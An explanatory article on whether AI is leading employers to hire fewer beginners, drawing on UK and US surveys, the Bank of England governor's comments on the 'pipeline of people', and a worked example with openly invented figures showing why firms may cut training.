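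Firms may also have reasons unrelated to automation to hire fewer beginners. In the survey, about 35% of employers rated graduates below expectations at adapting to work, and 29% had seen more performance problems among new recruits, up from 12% in 2022. Just over half had increased the induction time they spent on professional conduct. These problems and the extra induction time make beginners more expensive to train.

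An American survey gives a more optimistic picture than ISE's. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work asked nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters about entry-level hiring in 2025. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% had increased entry-level hiring and 13% had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

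The CHRO Association, a body for heads of personnel, reports the same 46% as the share of employers that said AI had increased their entry-level hiring. The Chamber describes it as the share reporting an overall increase, which could have had many causes. The Association's own account supports the Chamber's more cautious reading, since only 27% of respondents said their growing use of AI was driving the gains. The survey also counts employers, not jobs, and American companies have hired more freely than British ones. Still, it shows that adopting AI doesn't always lead a firm to recruit fewer beginners.

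### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

In a BBC interview on 19 December 2025, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey raised the longer-term problem of what AI is doing to "the pipeline of people". Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (2025) reports that he said Britain still needs people to work their way up to become senior consultants, lawyers and accountants.

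Bailey was raising a question more than making a forecast. He also asked whether AI was changing the pipeline at all, and was unsure it would if people worked alongside it, according to eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause 'Mass Unemployment'*.

Recruiting fewer beginners is risky because the resulting shortage of experts appears only years later. Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 beginners a year, and 600 of them reach a senior level six years later. If it recruits only 700 a year from 2025 to 2027, 420 will reach that level in each year from 2031 to 2033. Employers that notice the shortage in 2031 can't fix it by recruiting more beginners that year, because those recruits won't be ready until 2037.

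Routine tasks may matter for learning as well as for output. Fortune (2026) reported in June that banks have juniors build presentations and valuation models partly to teach them the business. An analyst who has built dozens of valuations by hand may be better at spotting a bad one. If AI builds them all, even the juniors a bank hires could learn less. Some banks are still recruiting heavily. Bank of America had 2,000 summer interns and another 2,000 full-time recruits due to start in June.

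The concern is most advanced in software. *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026) reports that large South Korean technology companies have mostly suspended open recruitment of junior engineers and now hire experienced people as needed. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies doing this may later lack the people to maintain complex systems. Both papers describe a plausible mechanism, but a shortage would take years to appear, so there is still little evidence for or against it.

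A shortage isn't certain, because the beginners whom leading firms turn away may train elsewhere. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. According to the paper, though, these graduates may lose access to the most productive mentors and firms, which could still reduce the supply of expertise.

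AI may also reduce the need for senior staff by the time today's beginners would have reached that level. If AI can do most of a senior accountant's work by 2031, the 420 new seniors in the example may be enough. But a firm that stops training people now is relying on that happening, and it will take years to recover if it doesn't.

### Why a firm may cut training anyway

A company that saw the shortage coming might still decide not to train anyone, because the employees it pays to train can leave for a rival that paid nothing. AI makes this problem worse if it lowers the value of the work juniors do while they learn.

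The table gives invented figures for a firm that trains a beginner for two years and then keeps them for another two. Once trained, the employee is worth £15,000 a year more to the firm than they cost. AI software could do the trainee's routine work for £20,000 a year, so the firm values that work at £20,000 instead of £35,000.

| | Without AI (£) | With AI (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's pay and seniors' time, two years | 80,000 | 80,000 |
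| Value of the trainee's routine work | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Net cost of training | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Return over the next two years | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Firm's overall gain or loss | +20,000 | −10,000 |

If the trainee leaves after two years, the firm makes a profit without AI but a loss with it. With AI, the firm would need to keep the employee for at least two years and eight months after training to break even, and a rival with no training costs to recover can tempt them away by offering some of that £15,000 as extra pay.

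The training would still be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Over ten years, the trained employee produces £150,000 more than they would cost at the original salary, far more than the £40,000 spent on training. But most of the benefit goes to later employers and to the employee, whose pay rises. Each firm would like its competitors to do the training, and if they all leave it to each other, they will all be short of experienced staff.

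Firms can reduce the problem by raising pay as trainees gain experience or by asking those who leave early to repay part of the cost. They can also pay less during training, though the minimum wage limits how much less. Britain's apprenticeship levy helps because large employers pay it whether or not they train anybody, which gives them a reason to train apprentices and get some of the money back. But the levy covers courses and assessments, and the firm still has to pay apprentices' wages and find time to supervise them.
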